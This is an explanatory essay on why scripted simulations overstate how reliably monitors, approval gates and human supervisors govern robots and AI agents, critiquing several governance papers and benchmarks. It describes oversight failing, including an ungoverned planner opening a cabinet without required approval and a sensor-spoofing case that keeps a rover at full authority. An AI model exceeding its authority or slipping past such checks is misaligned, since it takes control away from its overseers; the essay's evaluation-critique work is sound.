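# Why scripted-scenario simulations overstate the reliability of autonomous system governance

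## What does it mean to test the governance of an autonomous system in simulation?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task for some time without a person directing each step. Examples include drones, delivery robots, driverless cars and AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by using other software). A system's governance consists of the rules, monitors, people and controls that determine what it may do and that stop or correct it. Its authority is the set of actions it may take at a given moment without asking a human. A drone might have the authority to choose its route around a storm but not to leave a particular valley.

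Developers often test governance in simulation. They run the system's software inside a computer model of the world, stage situations in which it should stop, call for help or obey an override, and count how often it does. They then report the success rate as the reliability of the oversight. Judging whether this is justified requires knowing what the model included, because governance consists of more than rules.

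Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, set out the parts for robots with some precision. The agent, which does the planning, only proposes an action. A separate governance layer answers each proposal in one of four ways: it allows the action, modifies it (to a lower speed, say), denies it or escalates it to a human. Once the action has begun, the layer goes on monitoring and can pause it, stop it, return the robot to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person. In their notation, slightly simplified, the action that the robot executes is

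E = GOV(P, C, Π, Γ, Ω)

where P is the agent's proposal, C the skill it wants to use, Π the policies in force, Γ the context, including who holds authority, and Ω the observations that come in while the robot works. On a street, Γ and Ω come from the street. In a simulation somebody has to write them.

### The oversight chain

Suppose a delivery robot must ask a human supervisor before it enters a restricted area, and police tape blocks the pavement on its route. The rule works only if six steps, together called the oversight chain, happen in order. First, the robot has to detect the tape or find the area marked on its map. Second, its software has to classify the situation as one that needs permission, stop the wheels and raise an alert. Third, the alert has to reach a person, which takes a working mobile connection and a supervisor who is at the desk and not busy with another robot. Fourth,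 that person has to decide, probably from a camera picture. Fifth, the decision has to go back as a command. Sixth, the command has to take effect, which means that the robot receives it and turns round before it has rolled under the tape.

The chance that the whole chain works is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆, where each factor is the chance that a link works given that the earlier links have worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that the four links that are mostly machinery each work 99 per cent of the time, and the two that depend on people (reaching someone, and getting the right decision) each work 90 per cent of the time. The whole chain then works about 78 per cent of the time. A model that assumes the two human links always work would give about 96 per cent.

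The people who oversee an autonomous system do make mistakes. In 2022 a Serve Robotics robot crossed a police line near Hollywood High School in Los Angeles, during the response to a suspected school shooting. A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that Serve's standard procedure was to reroute and not to cross barrier tape, but "the robot supervisor believed they were being waved through". According to TechCrunch's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the robot hovered at the street corner until someone lifted the tape, and a remote operator, not the self-driving software, chose to go in. By the company's account, the rule was sound and a person was in charge, but that person made the wrong decision. Prada (2026), in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene*, reported another robot in the middle of a police operation, this time in Arizona.

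Links can also fail together. A Coco Robotics robot crashed into a bus shelter. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, a Coco vice president attributes the crash to muted light, which made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and to a remote operator's decision to steer around a post by going through the shelter.

### Why developers simulate

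Police cordons are too rare for anyone to find out how often such a chain holds by waiting for them. Staging rare events on real streets is slow and expensive, and no one would stage some of them, such as a child running into the road, with a real child. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show, with statistical confidence, that driverless cars have a death rate comparable to that of human drivers, and that a software change can require fresh evidence. A simulator can repeat a hazardous situation on request and run many copies of it in parallel without endangering anybody. Simulation is also used for training. *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023), from the US defence research agency DARPA, describes systems learning autonomy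 in simulation because learning in the real world is expensive, with a test on the physical machine at the end.

Such a test runs the software in a virtual test environment, which is made up of models of sensors, vehicles, people and surroundings. Some parts of the set-up can be real. Engineers may run the real driving software against a simulated street (software-in-the-loop), plug in the real onboard computer (hardware-in-the-loop), or have a real car brake for simulated pedestrians (vehicle-in-the-loop).

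The simulated environment usually runs a scripted scenario, in which someone has fixed the events, faults and opponents in advance, apart from random variation within set limits. For the delivery robot, the script might place tape across the pavement 20 metres ahead in light rain and have the supervisor answer "no" after five seconds. The tester lets the distance vary from 5 to 40 metres and the delay from two to ten seconds, runs the scenario a thousand times and calculates a success rate. The runs differ, but only within the limits the tester chose, so none of them includes an unscripted event such as a passer-by lifting the tape.

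### The familiar gap and the governance gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's results in simulation and its results in the world. Engineers have worked on it for years, mostly as a problem of perception and movement. *Fail2Progress* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from their failures, lists the usual causes. Real perception is noisier than simulated perception. Real robots respond with delays and flex in ways that simulators often do not fully model, real objects differ in shape and material from their digital copies, and the simulated physics of contact can be wrong. DARPA gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast, where its observations are very different.

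The governance gap is the part of the difference between simulation and reality that concerns oversight and authority. A robot that sees and brakes perfectly can still have this gap if it stops at the tape and sends its request, but nobody answers. Making the simulated tape look more realistic would not fix that. The two gaps overlap at the start of the chain, because a robot that misses the tape raises no alert. The rest of the chain depends on phone networks, staffing, training and company rules, so an engineer has to study the organisation to find out whether the simulation represents them accurately.

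Research on the sim-to-real gap has mostly left out remote supervisors, at least for cars. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies and divided a driving test into six components, none of which is a remote supervisor: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation (working out where the vehicle is), actuation, and the control computer with its software. Of the studies, 109 dealt with the realism of scenarios and road users, 105 with perception, and 62 with the vehicle's own behaviour and planning. Three dealt with communication networks, and three brought people into the loop to make the simulation more faithful. The search terms may have missed work on supervisors in other literatures, so these counts describe only research on driving tests. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025), a survey of the neighbouring field of AI development that relies on digital twins (virtual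 replicas coupled to a physical system), also reports a general neglect of human factors.

The familiar "objective gap" applies to governance almost unchanged. *Physical AI* (2026) describes it as a simulator counting an outcome as a success when it would be a failure in reality. For example, a simulated robot arm gets credit for pushing a part to the right depth in a fixture, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. A governance test has the same defect if it scores a success whenever the request leaves the robot. *Physical AI* recommends auditing the simulator's definition of success against physical outcomes to find such a gap, then redefining success and relabeling the data to fix it. For the delivery robot, the outcome to check is whether it stayed on the right side of the tape.

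### Three claims behind one success rate

"The oversight works 97 per cent of the time" could mean that the software applies its rules correctly, that the rules suit real-world conditions, or that people and organisations can use the authority they formally hold. Without further work, a simulation is good evidence only for the first claim.

Simulation can test whether a system applies its rules correctly, because the rules and the code that applies them can be the same in simulation as in the real world. Qin and colleagues audited 240,000 logged decisions from six control methods, including their own, across eight simulated tasks. Under their method, no request reached the simulated robot without first passing both required checks. They also prove that none can, because the design has a single channel from the agent to the machine and the checks are in that channel. Passing such an audit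 is meaningful evidence, and a violation would have exposed a bug with little effort. The result carries over to a physical robot as long as that channel remains the only one, which the proof assumes.

It is harder to test whether the rules suit the world, because the simulation contains only the situations its author thought of. Someone who writes the rule "Do not cross barrier tape" may not think of a person holding the tape up and waving the system through. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a book chapter on military AI, Schraagen describes a similar problem in driving. Road users settle who goes first by glances, gestures and local custom, often against the traffic code, and a machine among them has to recognise, among other things, whom an offer of space is meant for. The supervisor in Hollywood faced a version of this problem and got it wrong, despite being human.

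Acceptable rules also change from one environment to another. Qin and colleagues account for this with "environment profiles". Their simulation profile has relaxed limits on force and requires no human approval. The profile for a physical robot has stricter limits on motion, and the one for spaces shared with people adds approvals and restricted zones. The governance layer may allow a request outright in simulation but, on a real robot, impose a lower speed, a narrower corridor and a compulsory safety margin. This is sensible engineering, but if a team tests under one profile and deploys under another, it has measured its success rate for a different policy from the one it is using.

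The claim about people depends most heavily on the modeller's assumptions, because the modeller decides how quickly and accurately a simulated supervisor answers. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally in charge but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to make an independent judgement. The paper recommends that organisations test directly whether reviewers can judge independently, instead of taking the presence of a reviewer as proof of control.

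A supervisor can lose authority over a system simply by having too little time to intervene. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that US policy requires weapon systems to leave room for appropriate human judgement but supplies no mechanism to guarantee it. He argues that if a system acts by default while a person merely watches, any action it completes before the person can step in "was, in practice, taken without authority". Suppose the delivery robot waits ten seconds for an answer and then moves on. A supervisor who needs fifteen seconds to look at the picture has no practical authority over the cordon. A supervisor who is quick enough for one robot may also be too slow for many at once, as a robotaxi fleet's requests for help during a San Francisco blackout showed.

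### Which way the error runs

David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University who studies how people work with automation, wrote in a 2016 article quoted by Schraagen that developers can fairly easily use modern simulation tools to "demonstrate almost anything" if the conditions are ideal enough. Real conditions seldom are, so a system needs enough robustness to work outside the demonstration. Woods credits this observation to the control theorist John Doyle. In a later set of slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) goes further, arguing that AI developers overestimate the competence of their algorithms and underestimate the anomalies and surprises of the real world. Both claims are based on experience rather than measurement. Woods wants tests of how well people and machines coordinate when events disrupt their joint work.

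Applied to governance, the remark becomes a testable claim that success rates from scripted simulations tend to be higher than the reliability of the same governance in use. One reason to expect this is that reliability is the product of the six links' success rates. No link can work more than 100 per cent of the time, so a model that assumes a doubtful link always works, and gets the others right, can overestimate reliability but not underestimate it. Field results that matched or beat the simulated rates would count against the claim.

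A governance simulation may well understate reliability too, because other parts of it can be wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe both errors for driving tests. A simulator gentler than reality produces false confidence, and one that reports failures which never recur in reality produces false alarms. A governance simulation might give its supervisor a fixed delay of ten seconds when real supervisors answer in three, or test mostly faults that hardly ever occur. It may also omit help from people outside the governance process. If police officers often pick up a robot that approaches crime scene tape and turn it round, the robot will enter fewer crime scenes than its simulation predicted.

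## What do published governance simulations measure?

A simulated success rate can be too high or too low, depending on what went into the simulation. Qin and colleagues built a governance layer that checks every action a robot's planner proposes. They published their code, their logs and a detailed description of the set-up, so readers can trace where their headline figures came from.

The team ran 1,000 randomised trials in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with a robot arm on a mobile base. The layer blocked 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions before they began and detected 61.3 per cent of the violations that arose while the robot was working. In a separate test, it blocked every high-risk request that lacked a human's approval. The simulation produced each of these three figures in a different way, although they all look like measurements of how reliably the robot stays under control.

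### How the robot figures arose

In each trial, the simulator picked one of six robot skills, such as grasping an object or inspecting an area, and one of four environment profiles, which determine how strict the rules are. In half the trials, the agent attempted an action the rules forbade. In the other half, it began a permitted action, and the simulator injected one of six violations with equal probability: excessive force, excessive speed, too many retries, a result that failed its check, entry into a forbidden zone, or a person coming too close.

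The 96.2 per cent figure means that the layer caught 480 of 499 unauthorised attempts. The layer checks each request against written rules on what a skill may do, at what risk and in which environment, and the simulator creates each unauthorised attempt by breaking one of those rules. A correct check should therefore catch nearly all of them, so the 19 attempts that got through are more informative. These depended on context. For example, the agent called a skill that the system knew, but in an environment where the rules did not permit it.

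The layer refused no legitimate request in any trial. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the sharp line between authorised and unauthorised actions in their simulation, and they expect mistaken refusals in real deployments. They rebuilt two published designs for comparison: AutoRT, which screens a robot's tasks against a written "constitution", and RoboGuard, which screens its plans in two stages. Both matched the new layer at filtering requests. When different designs do equally well on the same attempts, the rate probably reflects how easy those attempts were to recognise.

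The 61.3 per cent comes from a monitor that watches the robot while it works. When a violation occurs, the simulated monitor detects it with a probability that the researchers chose in advance, which they call its sensitivity. They set this to 0.3 in the relaxed simulation profile, 0.5 in a profile for audits, 0.7 for a restricted physical robot and 0.9 for spaces shared with people. Each profile came up in about a quarter of the trials, so the expected detection rate is the average of the settings:

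(0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.60

The paper states this relationship as a proposition, proves it, and reports the observed 0.613 as empirical confirmation. The match confirms only that the simulator draws its random numbers and counts its results roughly as intended. No amount of simulation with these settings could show how often the force sensor on a real gripper would detect an overload.

The layer recovered from 90.7 per cent of failures, a figure that also comes at least partly from probabilities set in the simulation. One of the layer's tools returns the robot to an earlier safe state. For skills that allow this, the simulated attempt has an 88 to 92 per cent chance of success. The paper acknowledges that a real arm may be unable to get back to a safe pose.

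In the human override test, the agent requested medium-risk and high-risk skills in a space shared with people, and the simulator decided at random whether a human had approved each request. The layer let approved requests through and blocked the rest. With the override gate removed, every unapproved request went ahead, because nothing else in the system checks for approval. This is a useful test of whether the gate works, but Qin and colleagues say it does not measure the quality of human judgement, which would need a study with real users.

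The test covers the oversight chain's rule that a missing approval stops the robot, but not whether the alert reaches anyone or whether that person decides well. Real supervisors can differ most from a random signal in those two steps. The timing figures also exclude the time a person takes to look at a screen. The layer's checks before an action took less than 0.72 microseconds in 99 per cent of cases, and the paper estimates that passing messages on a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call.

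### What happens when the mix of violations changes

Suppose that all the detection probabilities were right. The overall rate would still depend on how often each type of violation occurs. The monitor detected 24.8 per cent of the cases in which a person came too close, and about 67.6 per cent on average of the other five types. If w is the share of violations that involve a person coming too close, the overall detection rate is

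D = 0.248w + 0.676(1 − w)

If the six types are equally likely, w is one-sixth and D is about 60 per cent, close to the published figure. With the same robot and monitor, D would be about 46 per cent if half of all violations involved people, and about 67 per cent if only one in fifty did.

More trials would not settle which figure applies, because they would only narrow the margins around the answer for an even mix. The margins in the paper, about three percentage points for the main rates, show how much the results varied between five random seeds (the starting numbers for the simulator's random draws). A thousand draws from a short list of violations are also far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Qin and colleagues chose the even mix so that every mechanism would be tested a fair amount, and they note that real deployments would have an uneven one.

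The 24.8 per cent figure averages two very different situations. The monitor is designed to detect people only in the profile for shared spaces, where its sensitivity is 90 per cent, and not in the other three profiles. An equal average across the four profiles is 22.5 per cent, which is near the observed rate.

This complicates the example in which half of all violations involve people. A site with that many people around would probably run under the shared-space profile all the time, and by the paper's settings the robot would then detect nine in ten intrusions. If someone had classed the site as restricted because they expected no visitors, it would detect none. The 46 per cent figure applies only if the robot keeps moving between profiles in the same proportions as in the test. So the choice of profile matters more than anything the monitor does, yet the simulation software picks the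 profile at random. The paper fairly calls the weak result a calibration challenge, but for an operator, calibrating would mean predicting where people will turn up.

### Does the sensitivity sweep answer the charge of circularity?

Qin and colleagues raise the objection that their experiment may be circular, because the detection rate roughly equals a parameter they chose. To address this, they gave all four profiles the same sensitivity, raised it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and ran 1,000 trials at each step. As sensitivity rose, the monitor detected more violations, and the rate of unsafe continuation (the share of violations after which the robot carried on unsafely) fell. They argue that this is an operational trade-off rather than a tautology.

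The table gives the values they report, with one column added for the sum of the two rates.

| Sensitivity setting | Violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| 0.2 | 16.5% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
| 0.4 | 31.8% | 47.8% | 79.6% |
| 0.5 | 39.6% | 40.0% | 79.6% |
| 0.6 | 46.9% | 32.7% | 79.6% |
| 0.8 | 77.8% | 18.6% | 96.4% |
| 1.0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.4% |

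Within each block of rows, every additional detection removes exactly one unsafe continuation, so the two rates carry the same information and must move in opposite directions. A trade-off would require high sensitivity to have a drawback. The researchers choose low settings in permissive environments to avoid false alarms, but the sweep reports no false alarms. Judged by this table alone, the best sensitivity setting is always 1.0.

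The sweep therefore does not answer the objection. It shows that the results depend on the parameter, which is already a premise of the objection. An answer would need a detection rate obtained another way, for instance from a monitor that had to recognise violations in noisy sensor data.

The last column jumps once sensitivity exceeds 0.7, when the monitor starts to check for people. The share of violations counted neither as detected nor as unsafe continuations then falls from about 20 per cent to 3.6 per cent. This drop of 16.8 percentage points is almost exactly one-sixth, the share of violations in which a person comes too close. The scoring probably does not treat an intrusion as unsafe when the monitor is set to ignore people. The main experiment has a similar remainder of 16.5 per cent, after 61.3 per cent detected and 22.2 per cent unsafe continuation. If this explanation is right,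 the headline claim that governance cut unsafe continuation from 100 to 22.2 per cent leaves out people whom the robot was set to ignore.

The formula also does not predict the gap between two of the results. The monitor detected 46.9 per cent of violations at a uniform sensitivity of 0.6, but 61.3 per cent in the main experiment, where sensitivity averaged 0.6. The monitoring of people in one profile accounts for about four of those fourteen percentage points. The close match in the main experiment between average sensitivity (0.60) and detection rate (0.613) may be partly luck.

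The study is still useful evidence about the architecture. When the researchers removed the monitor, detection fell to zero, and the designs that only filter requests in advance detected nothing once an action had begun. Those results would hold on a physical robot too. The paper also acknowledges that synthetic violations may miss new kinds of failure and ambiguous instructions, that repetition with several seeds cannot remove a bias in the scenario generator, and that all the methods it compares faced the same artificial mix. It presents the work as a precursor to deployment. It would be a mistake to quote 96.2 per cent, without that context, as the reliability of a governed robot.

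### A benchmark that derives its answers from the rules

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group, describes a benchmark that other developers could use to score how well a robot stays within its authority, rather than how well it does its job. In its example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug that is out of sight. The robot could look in a cabinet, but the cabinet holds fragile items and opening it requires a supervisor's approval. A planner built only to complete the task opens the cabinet, finds the mug and finishes the job. A governed planner requests approval first, receives it after 1.2 seconds, and then does the same. Both planners would get full marks on ordinary benchmarks, but the first scores lower on this one because it opened the cabinet without approval.

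The idea is sound, and the experiment shows why it is needed. The researchers compared four systems across 125 scenarios in a household simulator, 25 for each of five problems: restricted skills, deteriorating conditions, failures that need recovery, mid-task software upgrades, and human overrides. The governed planner scored 0.944 out of 1, and the same planner without governance scored 0.577. Two other ungoverned systems, modelled on published robot planners, scored 0.723 and 0.636. The governed planner completed about 70 per cent of its tasks. All three ungoverned systems completed 88 to 90 per cent, so task success alone would have hidden the differences between them.

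The benchmark marks each scenario against the correct behaviour, which its software derives from the settings of the fault it injects and from a policy table that lists every skill as allowed, forbidden or subject to review in each type of room. It uses no human judges, which avoids disagreements between them. The governed planner is the ordinary planner with five additions: a permission checker, a detector for deteriorating conditions, a version checker, a limit on the scope of recovery, and a logger. Nearly every kind of test therefore has a matching component in the governed planner.

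The governed planner used no forbidden skill. This is expected, because the software computes the right answers from the same permissions that the planner enforces. If the permissions table wrongly allowed the robot to open a bathroom cabinet where someone keeps medicines for another person, the robot would open it and the benchmark would mark the action correct. A mistake in the policy cannot lower the score, because it changes both the robot's behaviour and the answer key.

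Qin and colleagues tried to address this weakness by making about a fifth of the scenarios dilemmas in which no action satisfies every rule. One policy may forbid using a stove while another permits it, a human reviewer may not answer in time, or a fault may leave a gap in the log. These problems are realistic and don't arise in a simple permissions check, and they keep the governed planner from getting a perfect score. They are less useful as an independent test, because the benchmark rewards the more conservative choice when policies conflict, and the researchers built the governed planner to make that choice.

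To answer the objection that their design is circular because the benchmark rewards exactly what their own system contains, the researchers also included two planners based on other people's ideas. One follows SayCan, in which a language model proposes actions and a second function estimates whether the robot can carry them out. The other follows Code as Policies, in which a language model writes short programs that combine the robot's skills. The SayCan-style planner does not represent permission, yet it scored much higher than the ordinary planner, mainly because it tended to avoid restricted skills. The researchers conclude that the benchmark can detect governance-relevant behaviour in systems not designed for governance.

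The researchers simulated imitations of the planners, so that answer is weaker than it would be if they had tested the originals. In the SayCan imitation, a familiar skill gets a feasibility score of about 0.85 and an unfamiliar one about 0.15, with a cut-off at 0.3, and the paper notes that unfamiliar skills often overlap with restricted ones. The imitation avoids restricted skills because the set-up created that overlap. The paper also describes the Code as Policies imitation inconsistently, giving its detection of deteriorating conditions as 40 per cent in the system description and 88 per cent in the results. The reply shows that a system can earn points without a governance layer, but it leaves open whether real planners would earn them.

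Some of the component scores are more informative than the total. On recovery, the planner that blindly retries after a failure scored 0.998, and the governed planner scored 0.997. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their recovery scenarios were not demanding enough to separate the systems. After an upgrade, the governed planner's built-in version checker detected every change of version, but the planner scored only 0.32 for adapting its plans to the new permissions.

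The paper argues that a benchmark containing only problem-free episodes "would systematically overestimate governability". By the same reasoning, a benchmark limited to problems its designers listed would overestimate how well a system copes with unlisted ones. The researchers do not quite say this, but they call the link between their score and real deployments undemonstrated. They suggest comparing the rankings with later incident rates and having independent experts review the policy tables.

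### When the system's own authority defines "unsafe"

A success rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Burak Oktenli's research proposal to DARPA, *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, shows how much the definition can matter. It describes a controller that reduces a vehicle's authority as its sensors become less trustworthy. One module combines the sensor readings into a trust value between 0 and 1, and treats strong conflict between sensors as a sign of deception. A second module converts trust into four levels of authority: full speed, half speed, quarter speed with a return home, and motors off.

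In 350 simulated runs across seven hostile scenarios, 3.4 per cent of this controller's actions were unsafe, compared with 42.3 per cent for a simple on-off threshold and 18.7 per cent for a controller that switches to a simpler backup when things go wrong. Oktenli proposes to follow this with 75 runs on a small physical rover. In the rover comparison with the threshold, an unsafe action is any command that exceeds the speed or turning limit for the rover's current authority level.

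If an attacker deceives all the rover's sensors in the same way, the readings agree with one another, so trust stays high and the rover keeps full authority. It then drives at full speed towards a wall it cannot detect. The run contains no unsafe actions under this definition, because every command is within the limits for full authority. Yet if a rover on an empty field briefly exceeded quarter speed after losing some trust, that would count as an unsafe action. The definition measures whether the vehicle obeys the authority level the controller has given it, not whether that level is correct.

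The definition may also bias the comparison against the on-off controller, which has no intermediate levels. If Oktenli judges it by the graded controller's limits, it will commit an "unsafe" action whenever it doesn't slow down and the graded controller would have. Oktenli also proposes to divide the physical unsafe rate by the simulated one, which suggests that the simulated figures use the same definition or a comparable one.

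This is one author's proposal, and it describes the transfer of governance from simulation to reality as "unsolved", listing sensor noise, irregular timing and slow actuators as possible sources of the gap. Related work is at a similar stage. Oktenli (2026), in *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments*, reports changes of authority within about 150 milliseconds for a drone, but the 250 runs took place in a browser and the times come from a simulated clock. *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026), a technical report on a software authority engine, lists hardware-in-the-loop tests as future work. One of the engine's four inputs is "operator quality", so somebody has to supply a number for the human supervisor's competence.

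### Where the test and the system share a model

The clearest description of what such experiments can show comes from a more theoretical paper. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, asks how much review a chain of AI systems needs when each passes work to the next. In his model an agent gets a share σ of its outputs right and a reviewer catches a fixed share c of its errors, so the quality after review is

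σ + (1 − σ)c

If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of its errors, 90 per cent of the delivered work is correct. The simulator uses the same equation, scaled by the share of outputs that the reviewer sees. Azevedo compared the quality that his theory predicts for chains of various lengths with the quality in the simulator, and the largest difference over 28 conditions was 0.002.

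Agreement that close shows that the algebra and the code are consistent, which is all Azevedo claims. It would be astonishing in a real organisation. He calls the experiments "internal model checks" on a simulator built on the theory's own assumptions. The simulated reviewer has a fixed catch rate, so it never gets tired or careless, and the agents never learn what it tends to miss. "These are not small caveats", he writes. In one check, his formula for how long a system can run without human intervention scaled correctly but overestimated the actual times by about 20 per cent.

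When a test and the system under test share a model, the results can differ from the designer's assumptions only because of a bug, an approximation or random variation. Such tests are good at exposing bugs and bad approximations. They revealed the 19 requests that got past the robot's rule check, the poor adaptation to upgrades, and Azevedo's 20 per cent. They cannot reveal a mistake in what the two share, whether that is the list of violations, the policy table or the meaning of "unsafe", and otherwise their results just repeat the designer's assumptions.

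Some of these assumptions may be too pessimistic. For example, a real force sensor might well catch far more overloads than the simulated monitor did. But the system loses no points for exceeding its authority in a way that neither the rules nor the test includes.

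## How much can a list of scenarios cover?

Leaving situations out of a test inflates the reported reliability more when those situations occur often in use and the system handles them badly.

Suppose a tester has written k scenarios. Let p(i) be the share of real use that scenario i represents, and f(i) the chance that the system fails in it. Everything the tester left out goes into a single remainder, U. The true failure rate is then

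F = p(1)f(1) + p(2)f(2) + … + p(k)f(k) + p(U)f(U)

Scenario coverage is the sum of the listed shares, p(1) to p(k). A scripted simulation estimates f(1) to f(k) but not f(U), because it contains no runs from U. Anyone who quotes the simulated success rate as the system's reliability assumes that the system does as well in unlisted scenarios as in listed ones.

In an invented example, the delivery robot's list covers 99 per cent of its use. Its oversight fails in 0.1 per cent of the listed situations and 20 per cent of the unlisted ones. The listed situations contribute 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.1 per cent, to the true failure rate, and the unlisted ones contribute 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent. The true rate is therefore about 0.3 per cent, three times the reported rate. Halving the failure rate in every listed situation would halve the reported rate but lower the true rate only to about 0.25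 per cent.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) derives the same split for the accuracy of machine-learning models. The proof needs only the law of total probability, so it holds for any system. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives a starker, hypothetical aviation example. If 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident on one flight in ten million, and the other 10 per cent on one flight in a hundred, a passenger who cannot tell them apart faces a risk of about one in a thousand per flight, and making the good models even safer would hardly reduce it.

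A scenario list can also overstate the failure rate, if testers list mostly hard situations and the unlisted remainder consists of quiet pavements. For governance, there is reason to expect the opposite. Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that robotaxi companies rely on remote assistants for the situations their software has not learned to handle. The oversight chain therefore matters most in U. It may also be weakest there, because the vehicle has to know when to ask for help, and Koopman notes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

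A developer can reduce f(U), the failure rate in unlisted situations, without knowing what those situations are. Strigini recommends "backup claims", weaker safety claims that would still hold if the main one proved wrong. For the delivery robot, a backup claim might rest on a rule that the robot stops whenever it does not recognise something. If that rule cut f(U) from 20 to 2 per cent, the true failure rate would be about 0.12 per cent, with the same list and coverage.

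### Why the list runs out

The number of possible combinations of conditions is the product of the number of values each condition can take. Suppose ten conditions matter to the delivery robot, including the weather, the type of barrier, the quality of the connection and the supervisor's workload, and each has five possible values. There are then 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost ten million, and each additional condition multiplies the total by five. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the safety problem of driverless cars to this growth combined with the rarity of dangerous events.

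Many combinations are impossible or irrelevant, so the useful number is smaller. Pal and colleagues sorted 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people into 14 activities. When they also divided the recordings by six angles of tilt and three levels of intensity, 78 of the 252 possible combinations appeared. With a finer division, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code.

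Figures like that need careful interpretation, because a rare situation is not necessarily a hard one. A robot that has never encountered police tape in drizzle beside a parked bus may still stop for it. If we divide situations finely enough, every event is unique and no test covers anything. A useful list separates two situations when the system should, or might, behave differently in them.

Sometimes a combination of ordinary things changes what a car should do. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. A test list could include people, poles and stop signs and still miss this combination.

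Varying the parameters inside a scenario, as in the thousand police-tape runs, improves the estimate of one f(i) but does not fill such gaps or change p(U). The exception is when the variation crosses a point where the outcome changes. If the robot moves on after waiting ten seconds, and the simulated supervisor always answers within two to ten seconds, the robot will never leave without an answer in any run. Extending the range to fifteen seconds would effectively add a new scenario.

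How much a missing scenario matters depends on how many others are missing. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal each kind about ten times, and engineers could fix nearly all of them. The other world has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The same billion miles would reveal about 1 per cent of them. After engineers fixed those, the car would meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

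The second world's distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that each rare event is negligible by itself but together they make up much of the risk. In his slides, Koopman puts a question mark after the claim that the real world is like this. In a post from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concludes that any plan to drive, find failures and fix them one by one could fail because of a heavy tail, and that vehicles will need a way to detect when they encounter something unexpected.

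There is some evidence of heavy tails in ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. In tests of a command-and-control system that the paper also analyses, cumulative testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, so later testing has to find the rare ones.

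### Estimating what is missing

It is possible to estimate how much of the world a sample has missed, using a method that Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose an operator logs 1,000 requests for help and sorts them by cause, and 60 of the causes appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next request will have a new cause is

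f₁ / n = 60 / 1,000 = 6 per cent

where f₁ is the number of causes that appear once and n the number of logged events. To see why this works, pick any of the 1,000 requests at random and pretend that it came last. The chance that its cause does not appear among the other 999 is 60 in 1,000.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the estimate's average squared error in the worst case as about 0.61/n. For 1,000 events, that is a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points, so an estimate of 6 per cent is clearly different from zero but imprecise.

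The estimate is a share of logged requests, not of trips. If one trip in fifty leads to a request, about 0.12 per cent of trips will lead to a request with a new cause. The log also leaves out every case where the robot should have asked and didn't, so an operator would have to find those another way, such as by reviewing a random sample of ordinary trips.

Most importantly, the events have to come from real use. Suppose a tester applies the formula to a simulation that runs seven scripts 50 times each, and counts each script as a kind of event. No kind appears only once, so the estimated chance of something new is zero. That estimate is correct for the next run of the simulator but useless for predicting what will happen on the street. *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing with random inputs (fuzzing), describes a similar limit. If testing has found no error, the Good-Turing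 estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that one remains undiscovered, but only within the space that the fuzzer searches.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turn the idea into a rule for when to stop testing an AI agent. A developer who recalculates an ordinary bound after every test, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will stop too early more often than the stated confidence allows. The paper's method puts an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure. The bound holds at every step at once with a chosen confidence, say 95 per cent, so the developer can check it as often as she likes and stop when it falls below her threshold. On records of real coding-agent sessions, this bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks, and even tighter than one valid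 only for a single check.

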